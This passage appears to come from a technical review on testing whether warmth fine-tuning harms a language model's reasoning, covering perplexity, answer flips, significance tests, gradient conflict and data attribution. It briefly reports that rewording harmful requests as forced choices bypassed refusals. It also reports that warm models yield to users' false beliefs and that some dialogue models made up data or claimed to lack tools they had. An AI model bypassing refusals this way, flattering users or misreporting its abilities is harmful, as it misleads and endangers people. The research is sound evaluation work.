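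A single error also has little effect on the perplexity of a long text. If the probability of one crucial digit in a 1,000-token worked solution falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the average log loss rises by $\log(90)/1000 \approx 0.0045$, so perplexity rises by less than half a percent. If fine-tuning also makes each of the other 999 tokens half a percent more likely, perplexity falls overall.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in models compressed by quantisation, which stores the parameters at lower precision. On Wikipedia text, a compressed model's log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Such noise averages out, so it leaves perplexity unchanged even when it is large enough to spoil the model's writing.

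Perplexity also covers all the words in a text, including those that don't state facts. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) describes a test, built from Wikipedia, of whether a model gives a true sentence a higher probability than three false versions that differ in a few words, such as 1987 in place of 1985. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model had a worse perplexity on Wikipedia than the six-billion-parameter GPT-J but gave the true sentence the highest probability more often. People who checked text written by the two models also found OPT's more factual.

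A change in perplexity may not come from the words that matter. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". In pairs like this, the word that makes one sentence wrong accounted for at most half of the difference in perplexity. So if warmth training raised a model's perplexity on worked solutions, much of the rise could come from connecting phrases and punctuation, while the numbers in the solutions stayed as predictable as before.

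### A proof that averaging can hide a failure

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) turns the dilution argument into a theorem about a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. The proof relies on a 2025 result by Pasten and others about transformers, the design behind most language models. They showed that if two inputs of the same length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, a transformer's output probabilities for them are almost the same.

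Suppose a model copies a certain string correctly and confidently at any length. Flipping one bit in a string of $N$ bits changes only $1/N$ of the input, so for large $N$ the output barely changes. The model therefore writes the original string again and gets the flipped bit wrong. That bit adds one large term to the log-perplexity, but the term is bounded because the software keeps every probability above zero. Log-perplexity is an average over all $N$ bits, so the term's contribution shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

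For instance, suppose the model gives every bit of the original string a probability of 0.999, so the log-perplexity is 0.0010. If one bit is flipped, that bit has a probability of 0.001, and the log-perplexity becomes 0.0079 for a 1,000-bit string and 0.0017 for a 10,000-bit string, although the model fails to copy either one. The gradient from the failed string also shrinks as the string gets longer, so the error would hardly affect a cosine or an affinity score based on average loss.

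Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, using strings of 0s and the same strings with a final 1. As the strings got longer, the log-perplexities of the two versions converged, while the probability of writing the final 1 collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its reply. The theorem shows only that such failures exist for long enough inputs, not how often fine-tuning would cause one.

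### Trading accuracy for confidence

The other weakness has nothing to do with length. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c).$$

Different combinations of accuracy and confidence can give the same value, as in the first two rows of this table.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
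|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| 73.4% | 0.80 | 1.81 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 2.01 |

A model with low confidence can lose almost seven points of accuracy with no change in perplexity if its confidence rises. The third model is the most accurate but has the worst perplexity, because it is very confident in its rare mistakes. Veličković and colleagues plotted curves of equal perplexity and found that a model starting from random guessing often needs to gain more than 5 to 10 points of accuracy to keep its perplexity from rising as it becomes more confident, and must get every answer right if it becomes certain of all of them.

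Perplexity can mislead in studies of social training because training changes a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it, so comparing perplexity between those stages would mix changes in confidence with changes in accuracy.

Veličković and colleagues also checked how often perplexity picks the wrong model in practice. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the length used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. Testing at eight times the maximum training length is an extreme case of distribution shift, but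 it shows that a check that works well on inputs like the training data can fail when the inputs change.

### Perplexity as an alarm for collapse

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and works well for detecting severe damage. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied methods that change a single fact in a model by directly altering its parameters. Inserting one fact about the ownership of Twitter left GPT-J unable to write coherent text. They also produced damaged versions of three models at 23 levels of perplexity, from normal to about 50,000, and found that performance on standard tests fell steadily as perplexity rose.

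In one comparison, editing GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft instead of Apple as the maker of a product raised its perplexity to 6,275. Its accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, was 55%, barely above guessing. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto left perplexity at 68 and accuracy at 71%. Yet the first model passed a common check of whether an edit had disturbed an unrelated fact, and the second failed it. Measuring perplexity on fifty sentences was enough to identify the severely damaged models. But a developer can learn little from correlations over such a wide range about a rise in perplexity from 8.0 to 8.1. The researchers recommend perplexity for detecting drastic changes, not for comparing abilities precisely.

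The perplexity of a model's own replies can reveal a different kind of collapse. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to eight billion parameters on ordinary tasks, without training any social disposition. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions and used GPT-2 to score how predictable the replies were. After training on ARC, where every correct answer is a single letter, the Qwen models often replied to harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that judges safety, marked many of these replies as unsafe.

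The most accurate Qwen3 4B model trained on ARC scored 87% on that test, up from 78% before training. Llama Guard judged 49% of its replies to the harmful questions unsafe, up from 27%. Training had most likely left the model unable to answer in sentences, though the safety result made it look more dangerous. A high perplexity would have given a researcher reason to read the replies before trusting Llama Guard's judgments. But perplexity wouldn't have resolved every disagreement between tests. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on grade-school mathematics, was safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

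### Flips behind a steady score

Benchmark accuracy hides changes just as perplexity does. Dutta and colleagues call a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, a flip. Across seven tests, six ways of compressing a model changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, where the model must write out its working, two of the methods flipped between 12% and 30% of answers. Flips don't include changes from one wrong answer to another.

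Random damage corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to the model being less certain when it is wrong. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered MMLU questions correctly, the probability of its first choice exceeded that of its second by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one form of four-bit compression changed 13% of them but only 5% of the right ones.

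This explanation may be incomplete. If the original model answered 60% of the questions correctly, compression would change 3.0% of all answers from right to wrong and replace another 5.3% that were already wrong. For accuracy to stay the same, 57% of the replaced wrong answers would have to become right, compared with one in three by chance. That is possible if the right answer is often the model's second choice.

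Flips seemed to matter for conversation. Compressed models with many flips did worse than the originals on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues scored by GPT-4, even though their benchmark accuracy was similar.

As a complement to accuracy, Dutta and colleagues recommend the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

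Divergence cannot be negative at any position, so changes at different positions add up and cannot cancel. In the two-token example, if each position has only two possible tokens, perplexity stays at 2 but the average divergence is 0.15. On MMLU, divergence and flips ranked the compressed models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

Both measure change, though, and a model trained to be warmer is supposed to change, whereas a compressed model should copy the original. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text between 66 fine-tuned models and their originals, compared with 0.95 between random models of the same type. Fine-tuning therefore usually changes a model's output slightly but noticeably, and a divergence of that size after warmth training would not by itself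 indicate damage.

Divergence can also change when the answers do not. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that dividing both models' output scores by the same temperature leaves every flip unchanged. The divergence does change, because the temperature makes both distributions sharper or flatter.

### Answers lost and gained in fine-tuning

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) applied the idea to almost 30 combinations of models and later training. One compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after the instruction tuning that made it an assistant, so the disposition being trained is general helpfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers lost and gained, corrected for guessing.

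| Subject | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| General knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| All | 10.8 | 11.4 |

The overall score rose by only 0.6 points, but about 22% of answers changed. Mathematics improved a lot and recall got worse, which an average over all subjects would hide. The culture row covers only two tests, about sports and film recommendations, so its result may not hold for cultural knowledge in general. Harmon and colleagues left truthfulness and safety tests out of comparisons with untuned models, so the table omits the questions that social training would be most likely to affect.

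Their correction for guessing is too small in some cases. If accuracy on questions with $k$ options is $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after it, they subtract

$$\frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

from the share of answers that went from right to wrong. The first factor estimates the lucky guesses before training, and the second is the error rate afterwards. For a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, this removes 2 points. (The paper gives the corrected loss in this example as about 6%, but a raw loss of 10% minus 2 points is 8%.)

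The formula treats a lucky guess before training and an error after it as independent, but a question that a model had to guess the first time is likely to be one it has to guess again. For example, a model that knows the same 40% of the answers before and after training, and guesses the rest afresh each time, scores 55% both times, while 11.25% of its answers go from right to wrong by luck. The formula subtracts only 6.75 points, which leaves 4.5 points of apparent forgetting in a model that has not changed. However, this kind of noise produces about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain a row with 25.3 lost and 3.9 gained.

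*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports a similar turnover during RLVR, without any social disposition involved. An 8B model's accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. Part of that rise is unavoidable, since the list of problems solved at least once can only grow. Better evidence is that the model got some attempts wrong in 21% of 1,275 later checks on problems it had previously solved on every attempt.

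### Is a two-point loss real?

Suppose a developer tests a model on the same 500 questions before and after warmth training. Of the 400 answers that were right, 40 become wrong, and of the 100 that were wrong, 30 become right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though 14% of the answers switched between right and wrong. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also reports losses as a share of the originally correct answers, which would be 10% here.

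The developer can treat the two scores as independent or compare the answers question by question. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference at 80% accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}}\approx0.025,$$

or 2.5 points. The 95% margin is then about 5 points either way, far more than the 2-point loss.

A paired comparison is more precise because it accounts for both models answering the same questions. If the models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the flip rate divided by the number of questions, $\sqrt{0.14/500}\approx0.017$. The margin of error shrinks to about 3.3 points, but the interval still includes zero.

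McNemar's test (1947) uses only the flips. If training made no difference to accuracy, each of the 70 flips would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and at least 40 would be losses about 14% of the time. The developer therefore cannot conclude from this result that training reduced accuracy. If the model had instead lost 11 answers and gained one, accuracy would have fallen by the same 2 points, but at least 11 of the 12 flips would be losses by chance only 0.3% of the time. For a given net loss, more flips make it harder to rule out chance.

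*PolyRoute* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the smallest difference that such a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 1% significance level: $3.42\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the flip rate and $n$ is the number of questions. For the developer's test this is 5.7 points, and detecting a 2-point loss at the same flip rate would take about 4,100 questions.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used the paired test on compressed models, with up to 25,282 questions. Two eight-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original model, but the second was 0.79 points less accurate, a difference that would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 comparisons. The flip rate alone could not distinguish the two versions, so Kübler and colleagues prefer to test whether losses outnumber gains.

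They also found flips in unchanged models. Rerunning the original model flipped 1.3% of its answers, and changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%, because of rounding errors. Sampling at a modest temperature flipped about 20% of answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The 14% in the example could therefore come entirely from sampling, unless the developer had the model choose its most likely token each time.

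A net loss that is not statistically significant may still matter if it is concentrated in one kind of question. Of the 40 lost answers, 25 might be about medicine, and better recall of film titles would not make up for them. Kübler and colleagues propose a test that uses the benchmark with the most significant drop and corrects for the number of benchmarks searched. For one compressed Llama model, pooling all the questions gave a p-value of 0.21, while their test gave 0.014. They compared many models, so this single result could still be due to chance.

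### What coarse tests leave out

Adding questions to a benchmark makes its estimate more precise, but doesn't help if the format rules out the behaviour that training changed. For instance, multiple choice gave Shi and colleagues' warm models no room to soften a correction. The format can also change whether a model refuses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which rewording harmful requests as forced choices systematically bypassed models' refusals.

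Standard questions also don't include a user who states a wrong belief, insists on it or sounds hurt. In the preprint of the warmth study, errors rose most when a sad user stated a false belief, by more than twice as much as on plain questions. EMOFACT adds the emotion but not the false belief.

Tests that are too easy or too hard are poor at detecting a loss of ability. On an easy question, the probability of the right answer can drop from 0.99 to 0.70 and the model will still choose it. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro ten times with some randomness, and 5,604 of the 12,032 questions got the same score every time. Such questions are little help in detecting moderate damage, whether the model always gets them right or always gets them wrong. A model that scores 30% on hard four-option questions probably knows only about 7% of the answers and guesses the rest, so forgetting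 everything would lower its score by just 5 points.

Benchmarks can also overstate the damage by counting a change of format as lost ability. When Harmon and colleagues asked a coding model who the president was, it could reply with an answer followed by program code or embedded in it. Other models trained on code gave a number when the instructions called for a letter. A program that extracts answers marks these replies wrong, and a developer would conclude that the model had lost information it can still provide. Harmon and colleagues warn that their estimates for such models depend heavily on how the answers are extracted.

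### The same problem inside a conversation

*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) measured how much an isolated test can overstate how well a model reasons in actual use. The researchers wrote 800 travel problems, such as adding up discounted tickets or finding the shortest walk between museums, and gave each to eight models in two forms. In the isolated form, the model got the data and a direct question. In the dialogue form, it played a travel assistant with search tools, and the question was the latest message in a conversation that already contained the same data.

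Most of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems, but all of them did worse in dialogue. The drop was generally larger for small models but still significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest commercial model in the study, which is now more than a year old. In one example, the instructions put sunset at 19:57, and a user asks for the last train that arrives before sunset. The model chose correctly in isolation, but in dialogue it gave sunset as 9:20pm and recommended a train arriving at 9:27pm.

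In dialogue, the models tended to answer immediately and then justify the answer, whereas they worked through the same problem first when it was presented in isolation. Some claimed to lack the tools for a calculation they could do. Others made up data, or multiplied a price by the discount percentage instead of the percentage left after the discount.

Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Adding earlier turns to the isolated problem lowered scores, and putting the dialogue into a single message raised them. Removing the tools often helped. Giving the isolated problem the assistant's role instructions lowered scores for about half the models. Telling the models to spend more time reasoning helped some of them, but it did not lengthen their replies, and most of the gap remained.

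The researchers did not train any model, so interference between training goals cannot have caused these drops. Much of the gap may arise because the models wrote out fewer reasoning steps, as probably happened with Shi and colleagues' GSM8K scores. The users were also neutral, and expressed no distress or mistaken beliefs that the model had to respond to. The study still gives a reason to distrust an isolated mathematics score as a measure of reasoning in conversation. If warmth training made a model answer even sooner in dialogue, its score on isolated problems could stay the same.

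### The case for broad benchmarks

Broad benchmarks remain useful because they are quick to run and everyone can compare models on the same questions. A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in minutes, so a developer can repeat the test after every change. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting in widely used models than earlier research on training in successive stages had suggested, and they could compare so many models only because public benchmarks already existed.

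A flat score is also evidence against general collapse. On 500 questions with four options, a model that fell from 80% to guessing would lose 55 points, about 22 times the standard error of an unpaired comparison and too large a drop for chance to plausibly hide. The flat GSM8K scores of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models therefore show that those models had not lost their arithmetic. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy alone may be enough when the benchmark closely matches what people will use the model for.

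Choosing a standard set of tests in advance also guards against searching through many results and mistaking a chance loss for damage. Some individual items will always show losses, and single AIME problems in the joint-training study showed both large gains and large losses. If someone runs twenty narrow tests on an unharmed model, about one should show a significant loss at the usual 5% level.

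## How would one test a social fine-tune for interference?

Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter model that already reasons well and wants to make it warmer by training it on a few thousand rewritten chat replies. The developer needs to know whether this training damages reasoning and, if so, why. The protocol below combines methods from separate studies. Nobody has validated the combination, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

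### Preparing the examples

The developer starts with one set of user messages and three sets of replies, one warm, one cold and one neutral. The same language model should write all three, so that the differences between them don't come from different models' writing styles. The replies should also match in length and layout, because gradients are very sensitive to format.

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, lettered options and JSON, and compared the gradients in eight models. (A different Kim and colleagues ran the puzzle-dialogue experiments.) Gradients from different benchmarks in similar formats had a cosine of about 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark in two dissimilar formats had a cosine near zero. A near-zero cosine between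 warm chat and multiple-choice mathematics could therefore come from the format alone. To check for this, the developer can also write each reasoning problem as a chat message with a conversational answer.

The developer should measure loss separately on mathematics, programming, factual recall and medical questions, since warmth may affect them differently. For each, the developer should collect both reference solutions and correct solutions that the model wrote itself, because the loss on a reference text can rise when only the model's wording has changed. Suppose a model solves a problem in one wording 50% of the time and in another wording 40% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 10%. After a warm step, these figures become 30%, 60% and 10%. Accuracy is still 90%, but the loss on a reference text in the first wording rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The average loss on the model's own earlier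 correct solutions rises by only 0.10.

The model's own solutions also have a direct mathematical link to accuracy. If $q$ is the probability that the model solves problem $x$, then

$$\nabla(-\log q) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\middle|\; y \text{ is correct}\right],$$

where the model samples each solution $y$ at a temperature of 1. For a very small step, the loss on these solutions therefore rises as fast as the log of the accuracy falls. This holds only if the loss adds up the log-probabilities over the whole solution and does not average them over tokens. With larger steps the link weakens, as in the example, because any change of wording raises the loss on old solutions. Reference texts remain useful for problems that the model rarely solves, since it has few correct solutions of its own to those.

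An alternative also uses the model's wrong answers. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and the scores go into a reinforcement learning loss. For mathematics, a programmed check could replace the judge.

### Gradients before training

The developer then computes gradients for the warm, neutral and reasoning losses. With LoRA, these should be gradients for the adapter's parameters, since training changes nothing else. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with an attention module and a feed-forward module, so there are 64 modules to compare. Measuring each one separately is worthwhile because Ding and colleagues found conflict in individual modules even though the overall cosine was near zero. But if the gradients were unrelated in all 64 modules, about three comparisons would still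 look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the developer should check any apparent conflict on fresh batches.

For each module, the developer records the cosine, the ratio of the norms and the inner product. Noise in individual examples pulls the cosine towards zero, and Kim and colleagues correct for this with

$$\tilde c = \frac{\hat c_{sr}}{\sqrt{c_s\,c_r}}.$$

Here $\hat c_{sr}$ is the average cosine between the gradient of one social example and that of one reasoning example, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ are the average cosines between the gradients of different examples within each set. If $c_s = 0.04$, $c_r = 0.09$ and $\hat c_{sr} = -0.012$, the corrected cosine is $-0.012/0.06 = -0.20$, which is a moderate conflict, although the uncorrected value looked like almost none.

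In Kim's experiments, pairs of datasets that shared neither a task nor a format type had cosines with a standard deviation of 0.008 around zero, so Kim and colleagues treat anything within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. A developer would need to find the equivalent range for chat replies, which are much longer than the answers in that study. The measurement takes little compute, since comparing all 35 datasets on a 7B model, with 64 examples from each, took about one GPU-hour.

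The corrected cosine weights every example equally, but a training step gives more weight to examples with large gradients. The inner product of the batch gradients, averaged over many batches, is therefore a better guide for predicting damage.

### A trial step

The next measurement is task affinity, the relative drop in the reasoning loss after one training step on the social data. The developer should use the same optimiser as in the planned training, since Adam can turn a harmless gradient into a harmful step. Adam's running averages should first build up over a few dozen batches while the parameters stay fixed.

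Suppose the reasoning loss starts at 0.500. A warm step raises it to 0.505, an affinity of $-0.010$. A neutral step on the same prompts would instead raise it to 0.504, an affinity of $-0.008$. Tone then accounts for the difference of $-0.002$, or a fifth of the harm. The rest comes from training on these conversations in any tone, so making the replies less warm would barely help.

A difference of 0.001 in the loss is easy to confuse with noise. If the difference varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.002, its standard error over 20 batches is about 0.00045. The estimated effect of tone is then only 2.2 times its standard error, so the developer should measure more batches before relying on the estimate.

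Repeating the warm step at half the size separates gradient conflict from curvature. If $\Delta_1$ is the rise in the loss after the full step and $\Delta_{1/2}$ the rise after the half step, then

$$\text{conflict} \approx 4\Delta_{1/2} - \Delta_1, \qquad \text{curvature} \approx 2\Delta_1 - 4\Delta_{1/2}.$$

If the half step raises the loss by 0.002, conflict accounts for 0.003 of the full step's 0.005 increase and curvature for the other 0.002. In a longer run, the curvature part would grow faster than the conflict part.

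Affinities change as the model trains, so the developer should repeat the trial steps at every saved checkpoint.

### Four training runs

The developer now trains four versions of the model: warm, cold, neutral, and warm with reasoning data mixed in. Earlier studies used either a cold or a neutral control, never both on the same model. Ibrahim and colleagues' settings are a reasonable starting point, including batches of 16 and a checkpoint after every half pass through the data for the first two passes.

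All the runs should have the same number of steps and the same order of messages. In the mixed run, the developer should add reasoning examples without reducing the number or weight of the warm replies, because otherwise the model might keep its accuracy only because it learned less warmth. The added examples can be the model's own correct solutions, which should teach it little new. A neutral run with the same examples would show whether they improve accuracy even without warmth training.

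Each version needs several random seeds. As Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) explain in *MAGIC*, random initialisation and data order can produce different models from the same data, and no analysis of the data can predict this variation. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, three seeds per version give a 95% margin of about ±3.4 points on the difference between two versions. Five seeds give a margin of ±2.2 points, enough to detect a 3-point loss.

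The developer also has to check that the warm versions are equally warm. A judge model that compares pairs of replies is probably adequate. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 80% of the time about which of two replies was more empathetic, and GPT-4o agreed 78% of the time.

### The same questions in different settings

Every version, including the original model, should answer the same questions in a plain form, inside a dialogue, with an emotional sentence, and with a false belief. Another set should combine sadness with a false belief, because warm models made the most additional errors on that combination. The emotional sentence should appear before the question in some copies and after it in others. In one of Shi's models, GSM8K accuracy fell by 6.9 points when the sentence came after the question and by 3.1 points when it came before.

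To isolate yielding, the developer compares the gap between the warm and neutral versions with and without a false belief added to the questions. Suppose the warm version gets 22% of plain questions wrong and the neutral version 20%. With a false belief added, the error rates are 35% and 27%. The gap grows from 2 points to 8, so warmth makes the model yield on an extra 6% of questions. A paired test on individual answers can show whether such a difference is larger than chance would explain.

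Generous token limits help to separate lost ability from changed behaviour. The developer should run the tests at two or more limits, with and without asking the model to show its working, and record how many answers are unfinished. If the warm version matches the original model at a higher limit, it had been running out of tokens. If it does so only when asked to show its working, it still has the ability but no longer uses it by default.

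Repeated sampling provides similar evidence. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If training lowers $p$ from 0.8 to 0.3, accuracy on a single attempt falls by 50 percentage points, but the model still succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99.7% of the time. It is much less reliable but can still solve the problem. This test needs problems with answers that are hard to guess, because random guessing on a four-option question will also find the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

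### From results to causes

The table matches patterns of results with their most likely causes.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, cold and neutral versions all do worse on plain questions | Forgetting caused by mismatched training data | Have the model reword the replies, train for fewer steps, or finish with brief mathematics training |
| Only the warm version does worse on plain questions, even with high token limits and many attempts | Conflict between warmth and reasoning | Mix in reasoning data, then try gradient surgery by module |
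| The warm version does worse only with emotion or a false belief | Yielding to the user | Add warm replies that correct the user |
| The loss disappears with more tokens or a request for working | Unfinished answers or skipped steps | Add replies that show their working |
| The warm version fails more single attempts but succeeds within many | Less reliable use of an ability it still has | Use brief reinforcement learning with checked answers |
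| The original model does equally badly in dialogue | The setting, not the new training | Change the instructions or tools |
| A warm prompt lowers the original model's accuracy as much as training does | A trade-off that the model had already learned | Use a warm tone only where users need it |

Several causes can lower accuracy at once. If the neutral version loses four points and the warm version loses five, the developer should fix the mismatched data first, since removing the warmth would recover only about one point. The cold version is a less direct comparison because cold training can itself raise accuracy, as it did for Llama 70B.

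For a warm model that gives in to users, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training data that shows "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test this. The developer would have to repeat all the tests after any such change, since training on replies that firmly correct people could also make the model contradict users who are right.

### Tracing the damage to training examples

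If the warm version does worse, the developer may want to know which replies are responsible. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a result. LESS, a 2024 method by Mengzhou Xia and others, ranks examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of a target task. It was designed to choose useful training data, but a developer could use the lowest scores to find replies that might harm the model's performance in mathematics.

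LESS now looks like a weak choice for this. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used it to choose training data for Llama 3 8B. The resulting models scored 60.0% on MMLU and 59.5% on GSM8K, while models trained on randomly chosen data averaged 60.2% and 59.6%. LESS also took 11 times as much computation. Kim and colleagues found that it favours examples in the target's format. When the target was MMLU, it chose lettered answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict.

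Style can also mislead these methods. Jiao and colleagues used LESS to find unsafe examples hidden in ordinary chat data. On Llama 3.1 8B, LESS had an average precision of 0.63, where 1 is perfect, but this fell to 0.37 when the data also included safe refusals that resembled the unsafe examples. The score for WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text directly, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). In a warmth dataset, LESS might likewise flag replies for their chatty style rather than for softening a fact.

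More recent methods follow the training process itself. Ilyas and Engstrom give each example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and differentiate the final result $f$ with respect to all the weights:

$$f(w) \approx f(1,\dots,1) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

Removing an example sets its weight to 0, so the predicted effect is $-\partial f/\partial w_i$. The MAGIC method computes these derivatives exactly by working backwards through every training step. On Gemma 2B, its predictions of the loss after removing a random 1% of the training data had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining.

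Quirke and colleagues compared MAGIC with three approximations on the small model GPT-2, using 400 retrained models to check the predictions.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the training run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint and an estimate of curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

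*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes an approximation to MAGIC that takes less compute but is so far less accurate. It reports 39% of MAGIC's score on a 92-million-parameter language model in a test that removes 1% of the data.

MAGIC is feasible at the size considered here. Quirke and colleagues applied it to a 7B model trained with LoRA on 130 million tokens of biosecurity and general text. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. But the method predicts losses for one seed and data order, so the developer would have to average over several seeds to learn about the training recipe in general. A predicted rise in loss also does not necessarily mean that accuracy will fall.

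A faster option needs only two altered copies of the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy towards a chosen output and another away from it, then compares their losses on the training examples. Applied to reasoning, with one small step in each direction, the comparison for a warm reply $i$ with gradient $g_i$ is

$$L_i(\theta+\eta g_r)-L_i(\theta-\eta g_r)\approx 2\eta\,(g_i\cdot g_r).$$

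A negative value means the reply conflicts with reasoning. Curvature cancels because it affects both copies equally. The method scores every warm reply without computing its gradient, but like any one-step score, the result applies only near the current parameters.

Some methods try to predict side effects before training starts. For one unintended behaviour in Qwen2.5 32B, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted a rate of 23%, but the rate after training was 63%. On two other models, the prediction took 10% to 27% of the GPU time that training took. A method this imprecise could serve as an early warning, but a low prediction would not show that the training is safe.

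Deleting influential training examples does not necessarily help. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this in four models of one to seven billion parameters, to try to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used gradients and curvature to select 2.5% of the training examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies in the selected examples changed the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly selected examples did.

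The developer should therefore rewrite the flagged warm replies, keeping the warmth but restoring any missing correction or reasoning step, and retrain. In a separate run, the developer should rewrite the same number of randomly chosen replies. If the model recovers equally in both runs, the attribution method added nothing. Luo and colleagues found a similar advantage for rewriting when they studied refusal, but did not test whether rewriting can protect mathematical performance.

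### What would refute the gradient account?

The gradient account holds that warmth harms reasoning because the two goals pull the parameters in opposing directions. Measuring gradients throughout training cannot test this by itself. Along any smooth path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$,

$$L_r(\theta_T)-L_r(\theta_0)=\int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_T} g_r\cdot d\theta,$$

so the gradients always add up to the change in the reasoning loss, whatever caused it. The account is testable only if it predicts the damage in advance or shows how to prevent it.

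One test would add a fifth run that trains on the warm replies but removes from every optimiser step the part that raises the reasoning loss. The developer would recompute this part at each step on new problems. If the run becomes as warm as the ordinary warm version, keeps its reasoning loss flat and still loses as much accuracy on plain problems, gradient conflict did not cause the lost accuracy. This result would need to hold across several seeds, and with the reasoning loss measured on both reference texts and the model's own solutions, since a poorly chosen loss could miss a real conflict.

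If the developer repeated the protocol with ten warmth datasets and those with the most negative initial tone affinity did no more damage than the others, gradients measured before training would be useless for choosing data, although conflict might still develop later. If a warm prompt alone reproduces the whole drop in reasoning performance in the original model, the harm does not require any change to the parameters. A near-zero cosine for the whole model would be only weak evidence against interference, since it can hide both local conflict and curvature.
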